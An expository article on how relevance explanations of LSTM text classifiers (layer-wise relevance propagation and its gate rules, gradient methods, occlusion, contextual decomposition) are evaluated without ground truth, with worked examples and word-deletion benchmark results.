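# Evaluating relevance-based explanations of recurrent neural networks without ground truth

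## What a relevance explanation claims and why it is hard to check

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time. Given a sentence, it uses each word in turn to update an internal state (a list of numbers). Engineers have used such networks to translate text, caption images and sort text into categories, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews. For sorting, a last layer turns the final state into one score per category, and the network predicts the category with the highest score.

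The prediction comes without reasons, and an explanation method tries to supply them. It takes the trained network and one input and gives every word a relevance score, which represents how much that word contributed to the output. Researchers have built many such methods, and their scores can differ greatly for the same network and input. It would be easy to choose between methods if the ground truth were known, meaning the contributions the words really made inside the network. Nobody can look this up for an ordinary trained network, so researchers have had to find other things to check the scores against.

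### How the network reads a sentence

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) present recurrent networks as one way to represent the fact that language unfolds in time. The simplest recurrent networks do this poorly over long sequences. During training, the error signal that should adjust how the network handles early words tends to fade or grow too large as it passes back through the sequence, so the network learns mostly from the last few words. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, avoids the fading with a separate memory cell. Gates, which are units with values between 0 and 1, control what enters and leaves the cell.

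At step t the LSTM has a vector x_t for the current word and its own output h_(t−1) from the step before. From these it computes some candidate content g_t and three gates, then updates the cell c_t and the output h_t:

g_t = tanh(W_g·h_(t−1) + U_g·x_t + b_g)

i_t = σ(W_i·h_(t−1) + U_i·x_t + b_i), with f_t and o_t built the same way from their own weights

c_t = f_t·c_(t−1) + i_t·g_t

h_t = o_t·tanh(c_t)

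W, U and b are weights learned in training. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and the products in the last two lines are element by element. The input gate i_t sets how much of the new content enters the cell, the forget gate f_t sets how much of the old content remains, and the output gate o_t sets how much of the cell's content passes into h_t. The last layer and the next step's gates receive the cell's content only through h_t. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) describes the gates as controlling the flow of information without being information themselves. Some methods build that view into their propagation rules.

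Take a cell that holds 0.8. The next word produces a candidate of −1, a forget gate of 0.9 and an input gate of 0.5. The new cell value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−1), or 0.22. Repeat the update over a whole sentence, starting from an empty cell, and the final value is a sum with one entry per word: the word's own i·g, multiplied by every forget gate that came after it. (A forget gate that stays at 0.9 for twenty more words leaves about 12% of an entry.)

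That sum does not give the ground truth about how much each word contributed, because each gate and each candidate depends on h_(t−1), and so on all the earlier words. In "never fails", the word "never" can affect the result by changing the gates and the candidate when the network reads "fails". The sum would count that effect as part of the contribution of "fails".

### What the scores assert

In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) define a word's relevance as its importance for or against predicting a chosen class, the target class. A positive score means that the word supports the target class, and a negative score means that it counts against it. The network they explained sorts sentences from film reviews into five classes, from "very negative" to "very positive". One LSTM processes the sentence forwards and another processes it backwards,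 and the last layer uses the final output of both. Each word is represented by a vector of 60 numbers, and most explanation methods compute a relevance for each number and add these up to get the word's score.

The test sentence "it never fails to engage us" is labelled "very positive", but the network classified it as "very negative". Arras and colleagues (2019) applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes the score of a target class backwards through the network to the words. With "very negative" as the target, LRP found that "fails" was strong evidence for the class and "never" was almost none. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, had explained the same sentence with "very positive" as the target, and "fails" received a strongly negative score. The two results are consistent because the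 first scores show the evidence for "very negative" and the second show the evidence for or against "very positive". A relevance score therefore can't be interpreted without its target class. To explain a single classification, the 2019 paper recommends using the class the network predicted as the target.

The heatmap for that sentence shows colours only. For short phrases Arras and colleagues also printed the numbers, averaged over many phrases of the same type, with "not", "very", "good" and "bad" standing in for words of similar meaning:

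| Phrase type | Target class | Mean relevance of each word | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| not good | negative | not 2.5, good −1.4 | 213 |
| very good | very positive | very 1.1, good 4.5 | 347 |
| very bad | very negative | very 0.8, bad 4.3 | 173 |
| not very good | negative | not 2.74, very −0.34, good −2.00 | 1,745 |

Anyone who reports 2.5 for "not" and −1.4 for "good" is claiming that, in this network and on these phrases, "not" raised the score for "negative" and "good" lowered it by a bit more than half as much. Under LRP the claim is stronger, because the scores of all the words add up to the class score, apart from some that the network's bias terms and a small stabilising constant absorb, so each one is a share of the total. The claim is not about English in general, and it does not carry over to the same word elsewhere. In the 2017 heatmaps for the target "very negative", for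 example, "not" and "n't" scored positive before words like "worth" and "good", and negative before "waste" and "horrible".

### Two sources of a strange heatmap

The scores for "it never fails to engage us" look wrong to a reader of English because "never", the word that turns the sentence into praise, gets almost no relevance. Either the network took "never" into account and LRP's scores fail to show it, or the scores are accurate and the network misinterpreted the sentence. Arras and colleagues name both possibilities, and the heatmap would look the same in either case.

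In this case, the network's predictions on related phrases provide some evidence that doesn't depend on any explanation method, and most of it suggests that the network is at fault. The researchers tested altered versions of the sentence. The network classed "engages us" as positive and "never engages us" as negative, so it can handle "never" before a positive verb. It classed "fails to engage us" as very negative, the same class it gave the full sentence with "never". The researchers had also tried to build a set of phrases in which a negation precedes a negative word, as in "never fails", but gave up because the network hardly ever reacted to the negation. It classed 81% of these phrases as negative, 18% as very negative and only 1% as neutral. The evidence isn't conclusive, since "never" could have lowered the "very negative" score without changing the class.

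The network also often misclassifies sentences. It assigns whole sentences to the right one of the five classes only 46.3% of the time (82.9% if the choice is just between positive and negative), so a faithful method should produce many odd heatmaps. Arras and colleagues had already warned in 2017 that an explanation can only be "as good" as the network it explains. For the table of short phrases, the 2019 team tried to exclude the network's mistakes by averaging only over phrases that it had classified as expected. This makes the patterns easier to interpret, but the table doesn't show how the method performs when the network is wrong.

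The ambiguity also applies to heatmaps that look plausible. A method that happened to favour emotional words would produce plausible heatmaps for a sentiment network, whatever the network actually used.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, ran into the same problem, mainly with images, and identified a third source of confusion. If a test alters the input, the output may change simply because the network has never seen anything like the altered version. They could think of no empirical test that separated these effects, so they turned to axioms, which are properties that any reasonable method should have. One axiom is that if an input and a neutral baseline differ in a single feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score.

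Axioms rule out some attribution methods, but they don't settle what "contributed" means. Sundararajan and colleagues, who propose integrated gradients, give the example of min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients moves both numbers up together in a straight line, and x₁ is always the smaller, so it gets all the credit. The Shapley–Shubik method from economics switches the numbers on one at a time, in both possible orders, and averages the results. Whichever number is switched on second produces the whole rise, so each gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer over the other seems somewhat subjective. Two sets of contributions are defensible here even though the function is completely known, which is a reason for caution about any test said to have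 the ground truth.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and proxies

Asking people which words matter is not a reliable way to check an explanation, as an example in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) shows. A network had to sort posts from 20 internet newsgroups by group. In one post, Joel Kolstad replies in a thread on whether radio frequencies can be used to measure distance. With the electronics group as the target class, LRP identified the surname "Kolstad" as evidence for that group. The person who marked the relevant words by hand had left it unmarked, as nearly anyone would.

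But the name occurs 13 times in the collection, and 11 of those are in electronics posts. Training on such data rewards a network for treating "Kolstad" as a sign of electronics. If the network did pick that up, LRP was right to mark the name, and a test that used the human's list as its answer key would have counted this as an error. Poerner and colleagues say only that networks "probably" learn the name, and the caution is justified: 11 out of 13 is a fact about the data, and the network might have ignored it. (Theirs was a convolutional network, which scans short windows of text and carries no state forward. Nothing in the argument depends on that.)

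Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. An explanation that marks "Kolstad" is implausible but quite possibly faithful. They consider explanations that are plausible but unfaithful to be the dangerous ones, and give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model arrived at it.

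Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should have no part in measuring faithfulness. People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model that well they wouldn't need the explanation. Labels supplied by people don't solve this, since they record what the model should have done, and a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. An explanation can also help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking heatmaps and would make better decisions, even though every heatmap was made up.

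Heatmaps assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg spell out without endorsing. The phrase "never fails" clearly violates independence, because what "never" does to the meaning depends entirely on the verb, and one number per word cannot show that dependence. Partly for such reasons, they expect that no method will ever be strictly faithful. An explanation simplifies, so it must be wrong for some inputs, and a critic who looks hard enough will find them. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

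With the ground truth out of reach, even a matter of degree has to be measured by a proxy, a quantity one can observe in its place, such as how far accuracy drops when the top-scoring words are deleted. This had not changed much by 2026. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from Copenhagen, notes that the proxies rest on different assumptions and that the assessment of a method can vary with the task and the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a stricter definition with two conditions. The relevance scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the input in specified ways, and the model's training must have covered inputs altered in those ways. A network trained only on complete sentences fails the second condition if the test involves deleting words.

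Tests of relevance explanations differ mainly in how much the experimenter knows beforehand about the right answer. Deleting the highest-scoring words requires no such knowledge, and neither does masking them and retraining the network. Human highlights provide a reference for comparison, but they record how people read the text. With documents assembled from several sources, the experimenter knows which passage is expected to contain the evidence, and with subject–verb agreement, which word. In addition and subtraction tasks, the correct output depends on two known numbers. Experimenters who plant a shortcut in the training data can check that the network relies on it, and those who set a network's weights by hand know the whole mechanism.

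## How the methods assign relevance to words

Most tests compare the same few explanation methods. Some of these methods measure how the output changes when a word changes, while layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the words. LRP uses a separate rule for each kind of operation in a network. Researchers have proposed several alternative rules for the gates of an LSTM, and these rules can produce very different scores.

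### Passing the score backwards

Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 for networks without recurrence. The method first runs the network normally and stores the value of every unit, then works backwards from the last layer. The unit for the target class receives its own score f_c(x) as relevance, and the units for the other classes receive zero. (f_c(x) is the raw score, before the network converts scores into probabilities.)

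Most layers are linear. Unit j adds up the values z_i of the units below it, each multiplied by a weight w_ij, and adds a bias b_j, so z_j = Σ_i z_i·w_ij + b_j. LRP divides the relevance R_j in proportion to the terms of this sum, using the epsilon rule:

R_i = Σ_j [z_i·w_ij / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j))] · R_j

The outer sum covers every unit j that receives input from unit i. The stabiliser ε is a small positive number that keeps the denominator away from zero.

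Suppose a unit has the value 0.5, made up of 0.7 from one input and −0.2 from another, and its relevance is 1. With the stabiliser ε set to 0, the inputs receive 1.4 and −0.4, which sum to 1. If the terms are instead 0.70 and −0.69, the unit's value is only 0.01 and the inputs receive 70 and −69. These also sum to 1, so individual scores can be very large even when conservation holds (the property that the scores add up to the output). Setting ε to 0.001 reduces them slightly, to about 63.6 and −62.7, and the stabiliser absorbs 9% of the total. Arras and colleagues used 0.001 for their sentiment network in 2019, and no stabiliser for their small arithmetic networks.

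The bias also receives a share of the relevance, which stays there because the bias has no units below it. In 2017, Arras and colleagues left this share at the bias by default, but they also described a variant that spreads it evenly over the units below. The total relevance then matches the score exactly, but each unit receives the same extra amount regardless of its value.

Activation functions such as tanh pass relevance on unchanged. If a unit's inputs sum to 3, its output is tanh(3), or 0.995, and the sum receives all of the output's relevance.

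### Four rules for a gate and its signal

An LSTM also multiplies signals by gates. A product has no separate terms that could serve as shares, so LRP needs another rule for z_j = z_g·z_s, where z_g is the gate's value and z_s is the signal's value.

Arras and colleagues proposed the signal-take-all rule in 2017. In the same year, Yanzhuo Ding and colleagues proposed a proportional rule for translation networks. José Arjona-Medina and colleagues also considered an equal split in their 2018 work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The 2019 comparison by Arras and colleagues included all three and a version of the proportional rule that uses absolute values:

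| Rule | Relevance of the gate | Relevance of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 | R_j |
| Proportional | z_g / (z_g + z_s) · R_j | z_s / (z_g + z_s) · R_j |
| Absolute-value | abs(z_g) / (abs(z_g) + abs(z_s)) · R_j | abs(z_s) / (abs(z_g) + abs(z_s)) · R_j |
| Half-half | 0.5 · R_j | 0.5 · R_j |

One step of a single memory cell is enough to show how much the choice matters. Let the cell hold c_(t−1) = 0.8, and let the next word produce a forget gate f of 0.5, an input gate i of 0.9 and a candidate g of 0.4. The new cell value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.40 + 0.36 = 0.76. Assume that the cell's relevance is also 0.76, as it would be if the cell's value were the score. The cell adds two products, so the epsilon rule with ε = 0 sends 0.40 to the product f·c_(t−1) and 0.36 to the product i·g. The product rules then divide these amounts as follows:

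| Rule | Forget gate | Old cell content | Input gate | New candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Proportional | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Absolute-value | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Half-half | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The proportional rule gives the two gates together about 0.40 of the 0.76. The input gate receives more than twice as much as the candidate because 0.9 is larger than 0.4. It's hard to see why their relative size should matter, since doubling either factor would double the product.

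The proportional rule has worse problems with negative signals. If the candidate is instead −0.4, the new word lowers the cell by 0.36 and the product's relevance is −0.36. The rule's denominator is now 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the gate receives −0.65 and the candidate receives +0.29. The content that lowered the cell therefore gets positive relevance. With a candidate of −0.9, the denominator would be zero. Arras and colleagues needed a stabiliser of 0.2 to keep the proportional rule numerically stable on the sentiment network, 200 times the value they used for the other rules. The absolute-value rule avoids both problems. For a candidate of −0.4, it gives the gate −0.25 and the candidate −0.11, but it still divides the relevance according to the relative sizes of gate and signal.

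Relevance that reaches a gate flows to the words through the gate's own weights. The product rule therefore determines both which words receive relevance and how much of it passes through the signals.

Under signal-take-all, the candidate's relevance of 0.36 passes unchanged through tanh to the sum inside it, which is about 0.42. If the current word contributed 0.30 to that sum, the network's previous output h_(t−1) 0.10 and the bias 0.02, the word receives about 0.26 of the relevance. About 0.09 passes back through h_(t−1) to earlier words, and the rest stays with the bias. The old cell content's relevance of 0.40 passes back to the previous step, where the procedure repeats.

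In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues followed this process over many steps in a simplified LSTM whose candidates depend only on the current word. Each word's relevance is proportional to its term in the sum that makes up the final cell value, so signal-take-all directly recovers each word's contribution to the memory. Like that sum, however, it doesn't count a word's effect on later gates.

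### Should a gate receive credit?

The 2017 paper by Arras and colleagues ignores the gate because its value has already been applied in the forward run. That value affects how much relevance the product receives from the layer above. In the worked step, the old content receives 0.40 because the forget gate was 0.5. With a gate of 0.25 and the same relevance per unit of cell value, it would have received 0.20. Poerner and colleagues give an equivalent description of the rule. They treat each gate as a weight that changes between time steps, and LRP gives no relevance to weights. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, gets the same result by counting the gate as part of the signal's activation function.

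Arras and colleagues also give a mathematical argument based on deep Taylor decomposition, a framework for deriving LRP rules from local approximations. They model the relevance of the product as σ(u_g)·tanh(u_s)·k, where u_g and u_s are the inputs to the gate and the signal and k is a constant. They then find the nearest point where this expression is zero. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so the expression is zero only where u_s = 0. Moving from that point to the actual values changes only the signal, so a first-order approximation assigns no relevance to the gate. The approximation is exact if the signal has no tanh. With tanh it can be far off, as they acknowledge. At u_s = 2, for example, it replaces tanh(2), which is about 0.96, with 2.

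The argument depends on the zero point used for comparison. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, illustrates this with the function x₁·x₂ at (1, 1). Integrated gradients gives each number ½ when starting from (0, 0), but gives everything to x₂ when starting from (1, 0). Both answers are correct for their starting points. Half-half corresponds to starting both the gate and the signal from zero, while signal-take-all corresponds to keeping the gate at its value and starting only the signal from zero. An LSTM's gates are never exactly zero, which favours signal-take-all, but holding them fixed ignores how they vary with the words.

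Signal-take-all can assign no relevance to a word that affects the score only through a gate. Suppose a cell holds 0.8 from earlier words and its value is the score. The next word adds no content but lowers the forget gate to 0.1, whereas the gate would have been 0.9 if the word's vector were zero. The cell ends at 0.08 instead of 0.72, so the word reduced the score by 0.64, but signal-take-all gives it a relevance of 0.

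Giving gates a share of the relevance doesn't fix this. In the same example, the proportional rule gives the forget gate about 0.009 of the remaining 0.08. If the gate's bias supplied an input of 2.2 and the word supplied −4.4, the word receives about +0.02, which has the wrong sign. All four rules divide what is left in the cell, and none accounts for what the gate removed.

How much this matters depends on how a trained network uses its gates. In the sentiment network, "not" received a mean relevance of 2.5 before words like "good", so at least some of its effect must have passed through signals. The later deletion and arithmetic experiments also favour signal-take-all over the other three rules. But Hao built LSTMs by hand for which the rule gives wrong scores.

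Arras and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the network. They propose an LSTM without a forget gate, in which the current word affects only the candidate and the remaining gates depend only on the network's previous outputs. A word therefore can't act through the gates at the step where the network reads it, but it can still affect later gates. This doesn't help explain a standard LSTM already in use. The same problem arises in Mamba, a newer recurrent architecture that also multiplies signals by gates and needs its own rules.

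### Methods based on gradients

A gradient shows how fast the output changes when an input number changes slightly. The simplest gradient method in the comparisons squares it:

R_i = (∂f_c/∂x_i)²

The squared gradient can't give a word a negative score, so it can't show that the word counts against the target class. When Arras and colleagues ranked the words of 2,210 test sentences by their relevance to "very positive", the squared gradient's top ten included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully". LRP's top ten included "funnier", "charm" and "excellent". A plausible list doesn't prove that a method is faithful, but the squared gradient would mix positive and negative words even if the classifier were perfect. The definition of gradient-based relevance varies between papers. Poerner and colleagues use the length of the gradient vector, and Hao adds up the signed derivatives.

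Gradient×Input multiplies each derivative by the input number itself:

R_i = x_i · ∂f_c/∂x_i

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between the gradient and Gradient×Input with two investments. Someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, and their capital in ten years will be 1.05 times the first amount plus 10 times the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, which the person can use to decide where to put the next dollar. Gradient×Input gives $105,000 and $10,000, the amounts that each investment contributes to the final $115,000. Relevance scores are also meant to show what contributed to the output.

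In a nonlinear network, Gradient×Input can miss most of an input's contribution. For example, if the output is tanh(x) and x is 3, the output is 0.995, but the gradient is only about 0.01 because the curve is almost flat there. Gradient×Input multiplies this gradient by the input, so it gives x a relevance of only about 0.03.

Integrated gradients deals with flat regions by averaging the gradient on the way from a baseline input x̄ to the real input:

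R_i = (x_i − x̄_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f_c/∂x_i (x̄ + α·(x − x̄)) dα

In the tanh example with a baseline of 0, this gives the full 0.995. The scores always add up to f_c(x) − f_c(x̄), apart from numerical error. Programs approximate the integral with a sum over points along the line, typically 20 to 300 according to Sarpong and Commey. Gradient×Input is the special case with a single point at the real input and a baseline of zero.

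For text, the baseline has to be chosen with some care. Poerner and colleagues used zero vectors as the baseline and averaged the gradients over 50 points. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, used a sequence of full stops, chosen after long experimentation and correspondence with the method's creators. They still had to leave out about 6% of their Yelp reviews because numerical problems made the scores unusable. Most points on the line don't correspond to a real sentence, since a word vector halfway to zero is generally not the vector of any word. The average therefore includes gradients from inputs unlike anything in the training data.

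### Removing a word or separating its contribution

Occlusion replaces a word's vector with zeros, runs the network again and records the change. One version uses the class score and the other uses the class probability:

R_t = f_c(x) − f_c(x with x_t = 0)

R_t = P_c(x) − P_c(x with x_t = 0)

P_c, the probability the network assigns to class c, depends on the scores of all the classes. If removing a word lowers every class score by 1, the word's relevance is 1 in the score version and 0 in the probability version. The probability version is therefore closer to what determines the classification.

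Occlusion scores don't have to add up to any particular total. If the output is x₁·x₂ and both inputs are 1, removing either one reduces the output to 0, so each scores 1 and the total is twice the output. But when two words supply the same evidence and either would be enough, removing one changes nothing, so both may score zero. Ancona and colleagues conclude that occlusion is better at explaining features in isolation, while integrated gradients is better at capturing the effect of several together.

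Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch and colleagues designed specifically for LSTMs, follows a chosen word or phrase through the forward run. It splits the output and the cell at every step into two parts:

h_t = β_t + γ_t

c_t = β^c_t + γ^c_t

The β parts come from the phrase alone, and the γ parts hold everything that involves other words. After the last step T, the phrase's score is w_c·β_T, where w_c contains the weights of the target class.

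To make the split, the method has to divide the output of a nonlinear function among its inputs. For two inputs y₁ and y₂, it gives y₁ the average of what y₁ adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second:

L(y₁) = ½ · [tanh(y₁) − tanh(0) + tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)]

With y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 2, the shares are 0.40 and 0.60, which add up to tanh(3). The averaging over orders is the same as in the Shapley–Shubik method. The method similarly splits the forget and input gates into sums of contributions. When it multiplies a gate by a signal, it expands the product into separate terms. A term counts for the phrase if both factors come from it, or if one does and the other is a bias. If one factor comes from the phrase and the other from another word, the term goes into γ. Murdoch and colleagues left the output gate whole because splitting it didn't improve their results.

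Contextual decomposition can therefore include in a phrase's score the effects its words have on one another's gates. Scores for single words leave these effects out, because the method assigns an interaction between "never" and "fails" to γ whichever of the two words it scores. The 2019 comparison by Arras and colleagues lists the method as one whose word scores sum to the class score, but the equations guarantee this only for a phrase and its remainder, not for separate scores for every word.

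The earlier example of a word that closes the forget gate shows how differently these methods handle gates. The word lowered the score by 0.64, and occlusion gives it exactly −0.64. Gradient×Input gives it about −0.32, which has the right sign but half the size. Contextual decomposition gives it 0, as signal-take-all does, because the forget gate acted on content that came from other words.

The methods also differ in cost. For a sentence of T words:

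| Method | Runs through the network | What the word scores add up to |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | squared length of the whole gradient |
| Gradient×Input | 1 forward, 1 backward | gradient times input, summed over the sentence |
| Integrated gradients, K points | K forward, K backward | f_c(x) − f_c(x̄), approximately |
| Occlusion | T + 1 forward | no fixed quantity |
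| Contextual decomposition | T forward | no fixed quantity in general |
| LRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | f_c(x), less what biases and the stabiliser absorb |

For a sentence of 20 words, LRP takes 2 runs, occlusion takes 21, and integrated gradients with 50 points takes 100. Each run processes the whole sentence, so the computation needed for occlusion and contextual decomposition grows with the square of the sentence's length. This hardly matters for 20-word film reviews, but it does for long documents. Contextual decomposition is also tied to one architecture. In 2019 Arras and colleagues wrote that it was not yet clear how to apply it to other recurrent networks.

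### When LRP and Gradient×Input coincide

Researchers have sometimes described LRP as another way to compute Gradient×Input, which is true for some networks. Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP with the epsilon rule equals the input multiplied by a modified gradient, if the stabiliser is small enough to neglect. The modified gradient replaces the slope f′(z) of each activation function with f(z)/z, the ratio of the function's output to its input.

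For the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, the slope and the ratio of output to input are both 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z. LRP and Gradient×Input therefore give identical scores in a network whose only activation functions are ReLUs. Sarpong and Commey state this only for networks without biases, but the proof also holds with biases as long as they are included in the denominator of the epsilon rule.

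A small example shows the match and how it fails. Suppose a unit computes z = 2·x₁ − x₂ + 0.5, and the score is 4 times its output. If both inputs are 1, then z = 1.5.

| Activation function | Score | LRP for x₁ and x₂ | Gradient×Input for x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 6.00 | 8.00, −4.00 | 8.00, −4.00 |
| tanh | 3.62 | 4.83, −2.41 | 1.45, −0.72 |

With tanh, the ratio f(z)/z is 0.60 but the slope is only 0.18, so Gradient×Input scores are less than a third of LRP's. With a single unit, the scores of both inputs shrink by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. In a larger network, the factor differs from unit to unit, so the two methods can rank words differently.

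An LSTM uses tanh for its signals and sigmoids for its gates. The sigmoid is a particular problem for LRP because it outputs 0.5 when its input is 0. At an input of 0.01, its slope is 0.25, but the ratio f(z)/z is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to produce meaningful scores for image networks with sigmoids, and suspected that these large ratios were the cause. Signal-take-all therefore has a practical advantage, whether or not gates should receive relevance, because it passes none to their sigmoids.

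The two methods also treat products differently. In Gradient×Input, the gradient of z_g·z_s reaches both factors, and multiplying each factor's gradient by its value gives z_g·z_s both times. In the worked cell step, the forget gate and the old content each receive 0.40, and the input gate and the candidate each receive 0.36. The total is 1.52, twice the cell's value. This double counting breaks conservation, but it also explains why Gradient×Input could detect the word that closed the forget gate.

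Ancona and colleagues excluded multiplicative units from their proof, but their formula applies to an LSTM if one treats the gates as fixed weights, as Poerner and colleagues do, because only linear layers and tanh then remain. Under this treatment, LRP with signal-take-all is Gradient×Input with the gates held constant and the slope of each tanh replaced by the ratio of its output to its input.

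## Deleting the words marked as relevant

A quick way to compare explanation methods is to delete the words each method ranks highest. If a method has found the words the network relied on, deleting them should hurt the classification more than deleting other words would. Computer vision researchers had already tested image explanations this way, calling it "pixel flipping". The deletion test needs only a trained network and some labelled sentences.

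### Two directions of deletion

Arras and colleagues ran the test in 2017 on their five-class sentiment network, which gets fewer than half of all sentences right. They used the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of labelled sentences from film reviews. They scored every word once, on the intact sentence with the true class as the target, and then deleted up to five words by setting their vectors to zero.

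If the network had classified a sentence correctly, its most relevant words were deleted first. Accuracy on these sentences starts at 100% and should fall quickly if the explanation method is good. If the network had misclassified the sentence, the words with the lowest relevance scores were deleted first. A strongly negative score marks a word as evidence against the true class, so deleting it should help the network classify the sentence correctly. Accuracy on these sentences starts at 0% and should rise.

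The 2017 comparison included only the squared gradient, LRP with the signal-take-all rule, and random deletion averaged over ten runs. LRP had the largest effect in both directions. The LRP variant that redistributes the biases' share of the relevance did slightly worse than the default, so exact conservation did not improve the results. On the misclassified sentences, the squared gradient did worse than random deletion.

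Accuracy is a coarse measure of the effect of deleting words. A deletion that cuts the probability of the true class from 0.9 to 0.5 does not change accuracy if that class is still the most probable.

### A scale from random deletion to occlusion

In 2019, Arras and colleagues repeated the test on the same 1,849 sentences with more methods and up to three deletions per sentence. This time they cut the words out and joined the rest, though setting the vectors to zero gave similar results. They also rescaled the changes in accuracy so that random deletion scores 0 and occlusion by probability scores 100.

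Suppose that, on sentences the network initially got right, random deletion lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points and deletion guided by occlusion lowers it by 50. A method whose deletions lower accuracy by 40 points then scores (40 − 10) / (50 − 10) = 0.75, or 75 on the scale. A method whose deletions lower it by only 8 points scores −5, worse than random deletion.

The actual results were:

| Method | Most relevant first, correctly classified sentences | Least relevant first, misclassified sentences |
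|---|---|---|
| Occlusion by probability | 100 | 100 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion by class score | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient×Input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| LRP, proportional | 15 | 11 |
| Random deletion | 0 | 0 |
| LRP, absolute-value | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, half-half | −3 | 3 |

The standard deviations were below 16 in the first column of results and below 5 in the second. The top four scores in the first column are therefore too close to rank, and Arras and colleagues describe these methods as on par.

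The clearest result is that, among the LRP rules for gates, signal-take-all nearly matches occlusion, while the other three do little or no better than deleting words at random. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* extended the curves to five deletions and found the same split. The proportional rule needed a much larger stabiliser than the others, which might have harmed its scores, but half-half did no better and has no denominator to stabilise. The gap between 97 and 66 also confirms that LRP and Gradient×Input differ on an LSTM, even though they coincide on some simpler networks.

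LRP and occlusion by class score both look much weaker in the second column, probably because they explain the class score rather than the probability. Take a misclassified sentence in which the true class scores 2.0 and a rival class scores 2.5. Deleting word A would raise the true class to 2.3 and leave the rival unchanged. Deleting word B would leave the true class unchanged and lower the rival to 1.8, which corrects the classification. Occlusion by class score gives A a relevance of −0.3 and B a relevance of 0, so A is deleted first and the sentence stays misclassified. If these are the only two classes, occlusion by probability gives A −0.07 and B −0.17, so B is deleted first.

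LRP, contextual decomposition and Gradient×Input also explain the class score without taking the other classes into account. LRP's result of 49 is about as good as occlusion's when occlusion explains the class score. Applying LRP to the difference between two class scores might bring its result closer to 100, but the 2019 comparison didn't include that.

### Why the squared gradient does worse than chance

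The squared gradient is never negative, so its lowest scores are close to zero and belong to words that hardly affect the output. When Arras and colleagues listed the words with the lowest squared gradients for the class "very positive" in 2017, the list included "into", "what", "that", "a" and "of". Deleting such words from a misclassified sentence will rarely correct the classification.

Random deletion does better because it sometimes removes a word that counts against the true class. If a sentence of ten words contains two such words, deleting three at random removes at least one of them 53% of the time. Choosing the three by squared gradient would remove only words like "of" and "that".

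The squared gradient scores −18 because it is unsigned and the task needs signs, so this score doesn't show that it is bad at finding influential words. In the other direction, the method deletes the words to which the class score is most sensitive, whether or not they support the class. Its score of 35 there is better evidence of how well it finds influential words, and it is still poor.

### A ceiling that itself deletes words

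Arras and colleagues chose occlusion as the top of their scale because its scores come from almost the same procedure as the test. Occlusion measures how the prediction changes when a word is blanked out, and the test measures how accuracy changes when words are deleted. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) deals with the same overlap in image explanations, where occlusion methods and the tests used to evaluate them both work by removing features.

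For a single deletion, occlusion's advantage is close to a mathematical certainty. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, prove that occlusion gets the best possible result on two tests that remove one word at a time. One test checks whether removing the top-ranked word changes the predicted class. With two classes, if removing any single word can change the predicted class, then removing the word that lowers that class's probability most will change it. With five classes this is only likely, because the remaining probability may be spread over several other classes. Zhou and Shah then ask why anyone who accepts such a test would use any method other than occlusion.

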